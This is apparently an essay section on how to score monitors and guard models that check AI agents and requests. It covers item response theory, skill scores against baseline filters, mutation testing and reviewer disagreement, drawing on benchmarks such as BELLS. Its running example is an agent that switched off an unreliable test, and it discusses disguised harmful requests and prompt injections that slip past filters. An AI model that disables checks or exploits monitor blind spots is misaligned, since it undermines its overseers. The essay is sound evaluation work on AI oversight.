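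A test also needs cases between the extremes. Sun and colleagues prove that if a system improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring test items, the test may miss the improvement, however often it is run. A test made up of blatant failures and extremely subtle ones could miss progress on everything in between.

The most common shortcut is to call a failure hard if many monitors miss it. This is circular when testers use the same monitors' results to choose the cases and to compute the scores. Suppose the two monitors in the opening example miss failures independently within each stratum. If the hard set consists of A's misses, 9 blatant and 80 subtle failures, A scores 0% by definition and B scores about 72%. If it consists of B's misses, 90 blatant and 30 subtle failures, B scores 0% and A scores about 79%, and three-quarters of the failures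 labeled hard are blatant.

Using a panel of monitors weakens this effect without removing it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, considers tests that keep only the items that few panel members get right. A member's vote matters only when the other votes leave an item on the borderline. The item is then dropped if the member gets it right and kept if the member gets it wrong, so the vote can lower the member's score on the final test but never raise it. On a set of coding tasks, this lowered the score of a member of an eight-model panel by about 4.1 points, compared with 0.4 points on a 96-model panel. On a set of exam questions, the drop shrank from 6.5 points with eight members to 1.0 with 64.

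A panel can also lower the scores of models related to its members. Li found that when half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family lost about 0.7 points relative to unrelated models. The effect is small, but it could change the result of a close comparison between two developers' monitors. Testers can reduce it by building the panel from monitors they won't score, preferably from other developers.

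An older experiment found larger distortions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding datasets with each of 18 models, removing the questions that the filtering model found easy. Filtering with stronger models lowered every model's scores, but the ranking changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter lost the most. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. Guessing would score about 33%, so the models' scores were close enough together that a few answers could change the ranking. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the apparent difficulty came from doubtful labels.

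### Item response theory

Counting misses also ignores who missed. As Sun and colleagues point out, difficulty should depend on how capable the systems that fail an item are, as well as on how many fail it. Item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed for exams, handles this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. In its two-parameter form, with monitors as the test-takers and failures as the items, the chance that a monitor of ability $\theta$ catches a given failure is

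$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a monitor has a 50% chance of catching the failure. The discrimination $a$ is how sharply that chance rises around $b$. When discrimination is high, monitors with ability just below $b$ usually miss the failure and those just above $b$ usually catch it.

The amount that one result reveals about a monitor's ability is its information:

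$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

Information from separate cases adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For a monitor with ability 0 and cases with a discrimination of 1:

| Difficulty | Chance of a catch | Information per case | Standard error after 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 0.20 |
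| 3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 0.47 |

Testers learn as little from very hard cases as from very easy ones, because they can predict the result of both. They need between five and six cases at either extreme to learn as much as they would from one at the monitor's own level. Blatant failures don't separate monitors, which is a reason to test near the monitors' level, but that may not mean using the hardest failures available. The right level rises as monitors improve. For a monitor with ability 3, a case of difficulty 3 is about 100 times as informative as one of difficulty −3.

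It might seem that item response theory would at least give more credit for a hard catch than for an easy one, but it doesn't. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the monitor catches failure $j$ and 0 if it misses. The likelihood of the monitor's results is highest at the ability where the derivative of its logarithm is zero, and for the two-parameter model this condition simplifies to

$$\sum_j a_j x_j = \sum_j a_j P_j(\theta)$$

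The left side counts the monitor's catches, weighting each by the failure's discrimination. Difficulty appears only on the right side, which is the same function of $\theta$ for every monitor that takes the same test. Two monitors with the same weighted count therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one caught harder failures.

On a test with only the three cases in the table, a monitor that catches the two easiest and one that catches the two hardest both have an estimated ability of about 1.54. Under the model, the second result is about 400 times less likely than the first at any ability. Testers can look for such unlikely patterns with person-fit statistics, and a monitor that misses blatant failures while catching subtle ones would deserve a closer look. But its ability estimate is no higher, so the case for giving more credit for subtle failures has to rest on something other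 than the statistics, such as the harm that catching them prevents or the behaviour of a strategic agent.

Difficulty affects the estimate when monitors take different tests. If testers ran A only on blatant failures and B only on subtle ones, the raw catch rates would be 99% and 70%, but these would be weak evidence of which monitor is better. The simulations in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) show that simple averages can misrank systems when each attempts only some items and difficulty skews the selection. Item response theory can correct for this if its assumptions hold.

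In the model, a monitor with higher ability has a better chance of catching every failure. That assumption fails for A and B. A is better on blatant failures and B on subtle ones, so no pair of abilities can reproduce their results. Testers would have to check whether a single ability underlies all the strata before relying on one estimate.

### Item response theory in safety testing

The largest application of item response theory to AI safety so far is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which covers 192 language models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. It scores models on their own behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully, and does not score monitors.

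Much shorter tests can often replace the full benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used adaptive testing, which picks the most informative next item given the model's answers so far. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen this way predicted a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and the resulting rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. These short tests used 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests got longer, and by 50 items random selection predicted scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

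Spagliardi and colleagues also shortened safety benchmarks substantially, and one of their methods may suit monitors particularly well. It sorts items into four groups by difficulty and takes the most informative ones from each group, so the short test still covers the full range of difficulty. Choosing items only for how informative they are could leave out blatant failures altogether, and then nobody could check whether a monitor meets a required minimum on them.

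Converting scores into ability estimates adds no new evidence about how the best models differ. On the benchmark where 67 models had scored above 95%, their ability estimates ran from about 1.2 to 6.1. The estimates look more spread out than the scores because the logistic curve stretches small differences near the top of the scale. On a 1,000-item test, a model that scores 95.7% has failed 43 items and one that scores 99.9% has failed one. Telling the best models apart more reliably would require more items that they sometimes fail.

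To apply the method to monitors, testers would first need a way to handle innocent cases, because a model fitted only to failures would assign the highest ability to a monitor that flags everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a version of this problem when the models that scored best at refusing harmful requests tended to score worst at answering harmless requests that looked harmful. Testers could set the monitors' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate before recording which failures each one catches, or they could estimate a separate ability for letting innocent cases pass.

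The second requirement is a large and varied group of monitors, all run on the same cases. Published comparisons include far fewer than 192. Quan and colleagues tested six models, Yeadon and colleagues eight, and Yang and colleagues 22. Estimates of discrimination are especially unreliable with few test-takers. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 items on one benchmark that looked most discriminating in the first half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised this to 68%.

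Automated grading is the closest existing case to monitoring, since language models also judge someone else's work there. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 17 models grading students' science answers. With so few graders, it used a simpler version that gives every answer the same discrimination. Estimates of the graders' ability were very stable, correlating above 0.99 between two halves of the answers. Estimates of the answers' difficulty were less stable, correlating at about 0.79 between two halves of the graders. About 20 monitors may therefore be enough to rank the monitors, but not to identify reliably which failures are hard.

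The grading study compared five graders in detail. On the hardest fifth of the answers in one dataset, even the most robust grader was right only 16.6% of the time, less than the 20% expected from guessing randomly among the five possible labels. This is partly because the graders' own mistakes determined which answers counted as hard. Some of the reference labels may also have been wrong.

Testers would also have to allow for failures that aren't independent. A monitor that misunderstands a codebase, for example, may miss all ten failures drawn from it. In the grading study, Cong and colleagues dealt with this by letting each grader's ability on a question differ from its overall ability. A monitor's results can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures this by treating versions of a judge's prompt,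 including a paraphrase and one with a typo, as the test items. A company choosing between two or three monitors will rarely have the data for any of this, but it can still compare their catch rates in each stratum at the same false-alarm rate.

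## The case for crediting only what a cheap check would miss

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a three-month trial of tornado forecasting. He forecast whether a tornado would occur in each of 18 districts in the coming hours, and 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

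| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

The same thing can happen to a monitor. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions with 200 failures, the monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate classifies about 94.9% of them correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly. On the third view of how to credit easy catches, a monitor's score should therefore depend on how much it improves on a simple alternative.

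### Skill scores

Gilbert did not conclude that Finley's forecasts were worthless. A hundred tornado forecasts issued at random would have been right about 1.8 times, and Finley's were right 28 times. Gilbert proposed subtracting the lucky hits before calculating a score. Meteorologists now use a general version of this correction, the skill score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect} - \text{baseline}}$$

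A skill of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative value means the baseline did better.

Finley's skill depends on the baseline. His percentage of correct forecasts gives a skill of −86% compared with always saying "no tornado", and 36% compared with issuing the same number of tornado forecasts at random. The −86% arises because a missed tornado and a false alarm count as equal errors, so his 72 false alarms outweigh his 28 hits. The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested a measure that avoids this, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley scores 52% on it, and a forecaster who always gives the same answer scores 0.

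### Replacing a filter or adding to it

Suppose a company already has a baseline filter that catches 95% of blatant failures and no subtle ones. On the opening example's test set, it catches 855 of the 1,000 failures. Monitor A catches 911 and Monitor B 880, so their skill scores are

$$\frac{91.1-85.5}{100-85.5} = 38.6\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{88.0-85.5}{100-85.5} = 17.2\%$$

Monitor A still leads, because subtracting the same baseline from both scores and dividing by the same number cannot change their order. But the skill score shows how little either monitor improves on the filter, which is not visible from a raw score of 91%.

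The result changes if the company keeps the filter and runs a monitor on whatever gets past it. The filter misses 45 blatant failures and all 100 subtle ones. If the monitor and the filter catch failures independently within each stratum, A catches about 45 of the remaining blatant failures and 20 of the subtle ones, so it adds about 65 catches. B catches about 40 and 70, so it adds about 110.

| Failures out of 1,000 | Monitor A | Monitor B |
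|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches, filter misses | 65 | 110 |
| Filter catches, monitor misses | 9 | 85 |
| Net gain from replacing the filter | 56 | 25 |
| Caught by the filter and monitor together | 920 | 965 |

The skill score is the net gain divided by the 145 failures that the filter misses. It penalizes B for the 85 failures that the filter catches and B doesn't, which is right if B would replace the filter. If the filter stays, it still catches those failures, so it doesn't matter that B misses them. A company should therefore use the skill score to choose a replacement for the filter, and the number of added catches to choose a monitor to run alongside it.

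B adds more to the filter than A does, even if the monitors' misses are not independent of the filter's. Depending on how much those misses overlap, A catches between 56 and 65 failures that the filter misses, and B catches between 70 and 115.

If $N$ is the number of failures and $b_k$ the filter's catch rate in stratum $k$, the number of added catches under independence is

$$N\sum_k w_k\,(1-b_k)\,c_k$$

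The filter thus sets the weight of each stratum, a choice that supporters of the second view leave to the testers. Here it raises the subtle failures' share of the weight from 10% to 69%.

Someone who scores monitors by expected loss can accept this formula too. If a filter already stops a failure, catching it again prevents no further loss, and the monitor in use receives only the failures that got past the filter. The two approaches give different scores when nobody runs the filter. A company whose only protection is monitor A benefits from all 891 blatant failures it catches, even if a keyword list could easily have caught them.

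As with ordinary catch rates, the comparison is fair only if the monitors have the same false-alarm rate, measured here on the innocent cases that the filter passes.

### A short prompt as the baseline

Commercial guard models compared poorly with a simple baseline in one study. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built a benchmark called BELLS to test five specialised supervision products. For comparison, they gave six general language models a prompt a few lines long, asking for a 1 if a request was harmful and a 0 if it was benign.

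The test had 330 plainly worded harmful requests, 330 benign ones and more than 4,000 disguised harmful requests, for example ones placed inside a fictional story. The BELLS score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms on the benign requests and a quarter each to the catch rates on plain and disguised harmful requests. The general models scored between 0.825 and 0.926, and the products between 0.646 and 0.820. The gap between the weakest general model and the best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, is well within the margin of error. NeMo was an older general model with a more elaborate prompt.

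By the formula, a filter that never flags anything scores 0.5 on BELLS. With that as the baseline, GPT-4 had a skill of 85%, NeMo 64% and Meta's Prompt Guard 29%. The low scores came partly from requests that a general model finds easy. The filter LLM Guard caught about 80% of the disguised requests but fewer than 1% of the plain ones. (These two columns appear to be swapped in the main results table, judging by the separate results for each type of harm.) LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were designed to detect disguises, so the test went beyond their advertised purpose. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage because it helped to label the requests.

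These scores bear on whether to replace a product with a general model, but a weaker product might still catch harmful requests that a stronger system misses. On harmful requests for expert advice, GPT-4 caught 9 of 30 and Lakera Guard, another of the products, caught 13. Lakera must therefore have caught at least four that GPT-4 missed, although its overall score was much lower. We would need both systems' results on each request to know how many catches and false alarms Lakera would add across the whole test.

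The baseline was simple to build but not cheap to run. The blog post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* acknowledges that checking every request with a large model increases computing costs and delay. If "cheap" refers to running costs, a large model could be the monitor under test, and a keyword list or a small model could be the baseline.

### Planted bugs that add nothing

Software engineers have discounted easy catches for longer. To measure how good a program's tests are, they plant small bugs called mutants, one at a time, and calculate the share that the tests detect, called the mutation score. Some mutants are so crude that almost any test detects them, and others duplicate what another mutant already measures.

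*Higher Accuracy and Lower Run Time* (Just and Schweiggert, 2014) defines both kinds exactly. For example, the condition "a and b" is true only when both parts are true. A mutant that reverses it to "not (a and b)" is wrong for every input, so it is trivial. A mutant that shortens it to "a" is wrong only when a is true and b is false. A mutant that changes it to "a or b" is also wrong for that input, among others. The "a or b" mutant is redundant because any test that detects the "a" mutant will also detect it. Of the paper's ten mutants for this condition, four are enough.

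They removed mutants that were redundant in this sense from ten Java programs totalling 410,000 lines. Each program had one set of tests written by its developers and one generated automatically, and all 20 mutation scores fell. The overall score dropped from 67.9% to 64.4% for the developers' tests and from 54.7% to 48.5% for the generated ones. For one program, Jaxen, the removal changed which set scored higher. The generated tests had led by 64.3% to 55.6%, but afterwards the developers' tests led by 47.1% to 46.1%. That final gap is small, and the two sets were not scored on identical mutants, because a mutant counted only if the tests ran the altered code.

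Redundant mutants can also mislead researchers who compare testing methods. According to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017), a large study by Papadakis, Henard and colleagues, *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment* (2016), found that an experiment's conclusions can change once researchers account for redundant mutants. The developers of Pitest, a mutation tool, warn in *Less is more* that people can raise their score just by switching on more types of mutant.

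A stricter score isn't always a better guide to real bugs, though. In *Test suite effectiveness metric evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) took sets of tests that had exposed real bugs, removed the tests responsible, and checked which measures scored the full set higher than the reduced one. The two best measures were the ordinary mutation score and a version without redundant mutants. Removing redundancy may make a score less inflated without making it much better for identifying the stronger set of tests.

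The mutation research supports discounting near-copies of one failure more directly than discounting whatever a filter catches. A redundant mutant adds no information because another mutant in the same test already supplies it. Testers may still learn something from a blatant failure of a new kind, even if it is easy to catch. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) comes closest to the filter rule, crediting newly generated tests only for mutants that survived the earlier ones. A new test that fails on the correct program gets no credit, so false alarms don't count as catches.

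### Adjusting forecasters' scores for difficulty

A weather forecaster in a desert where it rains on 2% of days can be right 98% of the time by always predicting dry weather. A forecaster on a coast where it rains on half of all days might be right 85% of the time. If the baseline is to always predict the most common local weather, the desert forecaster's skill is 0 and the coastal forecaster's is 70%. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, says one purpose of skill scores is to account for some forecasts being more accurate only because the weather was easier to predict.

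The adjustment also helps when developers report results on different test sets. If one monitor catches 95% of failures on a test where a standard filter catches 94%, its skill is 17%. If another catches 80% on a test where the filter catches 30%, its skill is 71%. Subtracting the baseline changes the order here, unlike in the comparison of A and B, because the baselines differ. But the filter's score is only a rough guide to difficulty. The filter may miss failures because of a quirk of its own, and a monitor would then get credit for catching failures that nearly any other check would catch.

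Combining very different cases can also create the appearance of skill where none exists. Suppose a forecaster covers a desert where it rains on 2% of days and another place where it rains on 98%, and always predicts the usual weather in each. The forecasts are right 98% of the time, but a baseline calculated from the combined records, in which it rains on half of all days, would be right only 50% of the time. The forecaster's skill would appear to be 96%, although it is 0 in each place. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle made a related complaint about Finley's figures, arguing that averages over such different kinds of forecast were worthless and that correcting them for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Testers can avoid the problem by running a real filter on the same cases as the monitor and comparing the two within each stratum.

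### How much depends on the baseline

A developer who chooses the baseline filter can often determine which monitor scores higher. If the filter catches no subtle failures, B adds more than A when the filter catches more than about 38% of the blatant ones, and A adds more when it catches fewer. A weak filter could also make blatant failures look difficult to catch. If LLM Guard were the filter on BELLS, a monitor would get credit for almost every plain harmful request it caught.

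A baseline can also look better than it is because of how the test cases were written. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, a successor to BELLS that covers 33 systems, first found that a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful requests. They became suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the requests. After they had those requests paraphrased, the small model's catch rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. If it had been the baseline, its original score would have given every other monitor too little credit. Testers should choose the baseline filter and set its false-alarm rate before seeing the monitors' results, and should avoid a filter related to any model that wrote the test cases.

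The credit also depends on which other checks are running. A adds about 65 catches when it runs after the filter alone, but about 10 when it runs after both the filter and B, again assuming independence. A's developer could truthfully report either number. In a layered system, the number of added catches measures how useful a monitor is in a particular position.

### What a second check is worth when the first one fails

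Counting only added catches treats the filter as if it always worked. But a software update may break it, or someone may switch it off. If the filter is out of action for a share $q$ of the time, regardless of which failures occur then, a monitor that adds $m$ catches to a working filter and makes $t$ on its own adds on average

$$(1-q)\,m + q\,t$$

If the filter is down 10% of the time, A's contribution rises from about 65 to 149 and B's from 110 to 187. B stays ahead unless the filter is down more than about 60% of the time.

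The case for redundancy is stronger when A is compared with a more specialised monitor. Suppose Monitor C catches every subtle failure and no blatant ones. It adds 100 catches to a working filter, many more than A does. But if the filter is down more than about 4% of the time, A adds more overall, because only A can catch the blatant failures the filter would have caught. A developer credited only for catches added to a working filter would have little reason to build that ability into a monitor.

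Combining several checks on the same case can also be more accurate than using any one of them. The BELLS team had three general models vote on a sample of 100 requests. The vote caught 94% of the harmful ones, compared with 90% for the best single model, and only one of the three models had a lower false-alarm rate than the vote. The team calls these results preliminary, and with a sample this small the improvement is a few requests at most.

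### How credit shifts as cheap models improve

If next year's filter caught 95% of the blatant failures and half of the subtle ones, the number of failures that A catches and the filter misses would fall from about 65 to 55. For B, the number would fall from 110 to 76. A's skill score would drop from 39% to 6%, and B's from 17% to −26%. B would then be a poor replacement for the filter but still a more useful addition to it than A.

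BELLS-O shows how quickly the baseline can move. In tests of whether systems could recognise harmful responses, Waibl and colleagues found that the small Mistral model caught 96.1%, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%. The small model cost about 1.4 cents per thousand cases and GPT-5.2 cost 95 cents. With the small model as the baseline, GPT-5.2 would get no credit for a higher catch rate. Its advantage was that it flagged none of the benign responses, while the small model flagged 6.9% of them. A score based only on added catches would leave out this benefit, along with much of the value of the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode, which is meant to clear false alarms from a fast filter.

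The specialised products had improved too, and the best of them now matched the general models at recognising harmful requests and responses. Their results on disguised requests were more mixed. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of these but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests in similar disguises, so it scores only 13% on Peirce's measure. The best specialised detectors did much better than the general models on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. PIGuard, for example, caught 92.1% with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. How demanding a general model is as a baseline therefore depends on the task.

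If testers update the filter every year, a monitor's scores from different years are not comparable, but if they keep an old filter, they continue to credit monitors for failures that a newer filter would also catch. Publishing each system's result on every test case would largely solve this problem, because anyone could then run a newer filter on the same cases and recalculate what each monitor adds. Overall catch rates aren't enough, since they don't show which failures both the filter and the monitor caught.

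## The case against marking contested cases right or wrong

The first three views disagree about how much credit a catch deserves, but they all assume that testers know which cases are failures. In contested cases, there may be no fact about whether the agent failed. Suppose five engineers review the earlier example of the agent that switched off an unreliable test, and three call it a failure while two call it ordinary practice. Most testers would record the majority verdict and mark a monitor right only if it flagged the agent. The fourth view holds that this label wrongly presents a disagreement as a fact. On this view, the testers have learned only that the engineers split three to two, and a good monitor should predict that split.

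The case against marking contested cases right or wrong comes from researchers who study how people label text. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), Basile, Fell and colleagues object to comparing a model with a single "ground truth" because often more than one answer is correct, and even when only one is, people disagree so much that it is hard to settle on a standard. Barbara Plank, a co-author, developed the argument in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had made a similar case in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained models to predict each reviewer's label instead of the majority's.

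### Scoring against individual reviewers

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a scoring method in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. Rather than compare a model's verdict with each reviewer's raw label, they try to estimate each reviewer's stable opinion, meaning the label that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times. They do this because reviewers make careless mistakes and change their minds, and a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to predict a careless mistake.

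They start with people who labeled the same item twice. If a reviewer departs from their stable opinion with probability $f$, the two labels differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-disagreement is $r = 2f(1-f)$. Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

In a large set of online comments rated for toxicity, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that divided them about six to four. For those comments, $f$ is about 17.6%.

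The next step removes these departures from the split. If a share $p$ of the labels say "toxic" and a share $p^*$ of the stable opinions do, then $p = p^*(1-f) + (1-p^*)f$, and so

$$p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

For a comment that six raters in ten called toxic, $p^*$ is about 65%. If the minority is smaller than $f$, the formula would give it a negative share, so Gordon and colleagues set that share to zero and treat the item as unanimous. Finally, they draw about ten labels per item from the corrected split, treat each as a separate reference label, and calculate any ordinary score. A model that calls the comment in the example toxic agrees with about 65% of the labels drawn for it.

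The paper's abstract describes the result for toxicity as a fall in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two figures belong to different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against majority labels. The 0.73 is for an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority verdict and would therefore score 1.0 against majority labels. Gordon and colleagues also tested a real classifier, and its AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. That is almost as high as the imaginary classifier's 0.73, so nearly all of the real classifier's remaining shortfall from a perfect score came from disagreement among people.

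They describe the imaginary classifier's results as the best that any classifier could achieve. That is true of accuracy but not of AUROC. A classifier that scored each comment by the share of people who found it toxic would rank a comment that 40% objected to above one that nobody objected to, while the majority verdict is the same for both. The imaginary classifier's catch rate was only 49%, which means that about half of the stable "toxic" opinions concerned comments that most raters found acceptable.

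The correction also depends on how researchers estimate $f$. A second method, which needs no repeat labels, gave an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.73. In a check on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, the correction moved AUROC only about a third of the way to the AUROC based on those raters' most frequent answers.

The study is five years old and its classifier is primitive by today's standards, but better models don't remove the problem, because people still disagree. A model that always matched the majority would be 63% accurate on the credibility of news articles, compared with 99.7% on which sense of a word a sentence uses. A direct replication of the toxicity figure is hard to find, but researchers still score models against individuals. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared six AI judges with 600 separate labels from five people, leaving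 out a sixth person who had agreed less with the others. On the fourth view this is questionable, since removing the reviewer who disagrees most tends to raise agreement whether or not that reviewer was wrong.

### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement limits how well any monitor can do if it has to answer yes or no. If a share $p_i$ of reviewers call case $i$ a failure, the best available verdict is the majority's, and the highest possible agreement with a randomly chosen reviewer over $n$ cases is

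$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

Suppose five reviewers are unanimous on 80% of cases and split three to two on the other 20%. A monitor that always gives the majority verdict matches a randomly chosen reviewer on all of the unanimous cases and, on average, 60% of the split cases. Its expected agreement rate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 92%, and no monitor can do better.

The reviewers agree with each other less often than that. Two reviewers of a three-to-two case agree 40% of the time, so across the whole test they agree on 88% of cases. A monitor can beat this figure because it can side with the majority every time, while some reviewers don't. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) make the same point more generally, using simulations, in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle risk,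 three people labeled the safety of 84 agent actions. They all agreed on 70 and split two to one on the other 14. Pairs of reviewers agreed 88.9% of the time, but a monitor that always sided with the majority would agree with a reviewer 94.4% of the time on average.

The choice between majority labels and individual ones can change which monitor ranks first. Consider two more monitors on the test with 20% contested cases:

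| | Monitor D | Monitor E |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unanimous cases | 97% | 99% |
| Sides with the majority on contested cases | 90% | 60% |
| Score against majority labels | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Agreement with a random reviewer | 89.2% | 89.6% |

When reviewers split three to two, a monitor that sides with the majority agrees with 60% of them, and one that sides with the minority agrees with 40%. The difference is 20 percentage points, compared with 100 on a unanimous case. Majority labels count both kinds of case equally, which gives contested cases five times as much relative weight as they have when monitors are scored against individual reviewers. D's lead under majority labels comes from the contested cases, and it disappears under individual scoring.

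Small panels make the majority label even less reliable. If 60% of all engineers would call something a failure, a random panel of five will reach the opposite majority 32% of the time, and a panel of fifteen 21% of the time. If a fifth of engineers disagree with the rest, a panel of five will still be unanimous about a third of the time, which hides the dispute. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, repeat a recommendation, partly from Aroyo and Welty, to use at least 12 to 15 reviewers per item. The agent studies discussed here used two or three reviewers per item.

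### Probabilities, "unclear" labels and referrals

A monitor could avoid the yes-or-no choice by reporting a probability $q$ that a reviewer would call the case a failure. Testers can then take the squared difference between $q$ and each reviewer's label, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a share $p$ of reviewers say it is a failure, the average penalty is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term is the same for every monitor, so a monitor gets the lowest penalty by reporting $q = p$. On the three-to-two case, a monitor that reports 60% gets a penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a certain "failure" and 0.60 for a certain "no failure".

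Gordon and colleagues object that software usually has to make a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment from a website or leave it up. Even if a model predicts a 60–40 split perfectly, at least 40% of people will disagree with the decision. The objection is weaker for a monitor whose users set their own threshold. A company that considers a missed failure four times as bad as a false alarm could flag any action that more than a fifth of reviewers would call a failure. But this treats the share of reviewers who call an action a failure as the probability that it is one, and the company still has to decide which reviewers to count.

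Another option is to give contested cases a third label, "disputed", as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Who Judges the Judges?*. Their dataset, C-SafeQA, contains 37,660 answers that four Chinese AI models gave to risky requests. Three other models judged each answer, and a fourth judged those they disagreed on. Human experts then checked between 20% and 80% of the answers, depending on how much the first three models had disagreed, and overruled the models where necessary. The final labels were 30,116 safe, 7,079 unsafe and 465 disputed. When scoring monitors, the researchers leave out the disputed answers. If a monitor answers "disputed", they calculate its results twice, counting that answer once as a flag and once as a pass.

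Only 1.2% of the answers are disputed, but 215 of the disputed answers are in a single group of 2,152, in which the request asked for a reply in encoded form. Without the disputed answers, 9.7% of this group is unsafe. Counting them all as safe would lower the rate to 8.7%, and counting them all as unsafe would raise it to 18.7%, so a range would be more informative than a single rate. The low overall share may also understate how often people would disagree, because many of the labels rest on agreement among models. Across all of *AURA-Eval*, reviewers were not unanimous on 78 of 243 items, although the items and labels were different.

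Adding an "unclear" label also gives reviewers another way to disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, people compared pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another preferred one of the answers. When both chose an answer, they agreed fairly well.

Testers can also give a monitor credit for sending a case to a person. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the potential benefit with six fairly small open-weight models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. On average, the models were wrong on 26% of the items. After Hu set aside the half on which each model was least confident, as if for human review, the error rate on the rest was 15%. At these rates, a model handling 1,000 cases would make 75 errors on the 500 it still decided, instead of 260 on all of them. If the reviewers made no mistakes, 500 reviews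 would prevent 185 errors, so referral would be worthwhile if a review cost less than 37% as much as an error.

The gain varied widely between models. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo-2-7B was still wrong on 25% of the cases it kept. The models were also overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 74%. Rescaling their confidence to correct this would not have changed which cases they referred, because it keeps the cases in the same order.

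Hu's reference labels were all yes or no, and one of the benchmarks left out items with middling human scores. The experiment therefore shows that low confidence predicts mistakes, not that it predicts disagreement. A subtle failure and a contested case might both leave a monitor unsure, but a careful reviewer can settle only the subtle one. If the monitor sends the switched-off test to one engineer at random, the verdict will be "failure" 60% of the time and "fine" 40%. Villate-Castillo and colleagues separate the two problems by training a model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much raters would disagree about it. Moderators choose how much predicted disagreement should trigger a review. It would make sense for an agent monitor to send contested cases to whoever writes the rules, since another reviewer would only add one more opinion.

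### What a written policy can settle

A company that runs agents needs to decide what its agents may do, and it can do that without knowing how engineers in general would vote. If its policy requires agents to ask before disabling a test, then the agent in the example broke the policy. The two engineers who called this ordinary practice were judging whether it was common, not whether it followed the policy. Testers can then mark monitors right or wrong as usual.

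Some splits between labelers also come from mistakes. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label almost 3,000 Reddit comments, then sorted the apparent disagreements into mistakes and several kinds of difference in interpretation. They found that the disagreements often reflected defensible readings. But a monitor that learned to predict the split would also get credit for predicting the mistakes.

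Scoring a monitor on how well it predicts the split among reviewers is most harmful with subtle failures. If one reviewer in five finds a one-line security hole and the other four overlook it, the best prediction is that 20% will call the code unsafe, although it certainly is. Correcting for unstable opinions wouldn't help if the four would overlook the hole every time. Showing them the line probably would help, whereas the engineers who disagree about the switched-off test have already seen everything relevant. The experts who checked C-SafeQA first labeled cases independently and then discussed their unresolved disagreements with the policy in front of them. A procedure like this helps testers distinguish contested cases from subtle ones before they choose a scoring rule.

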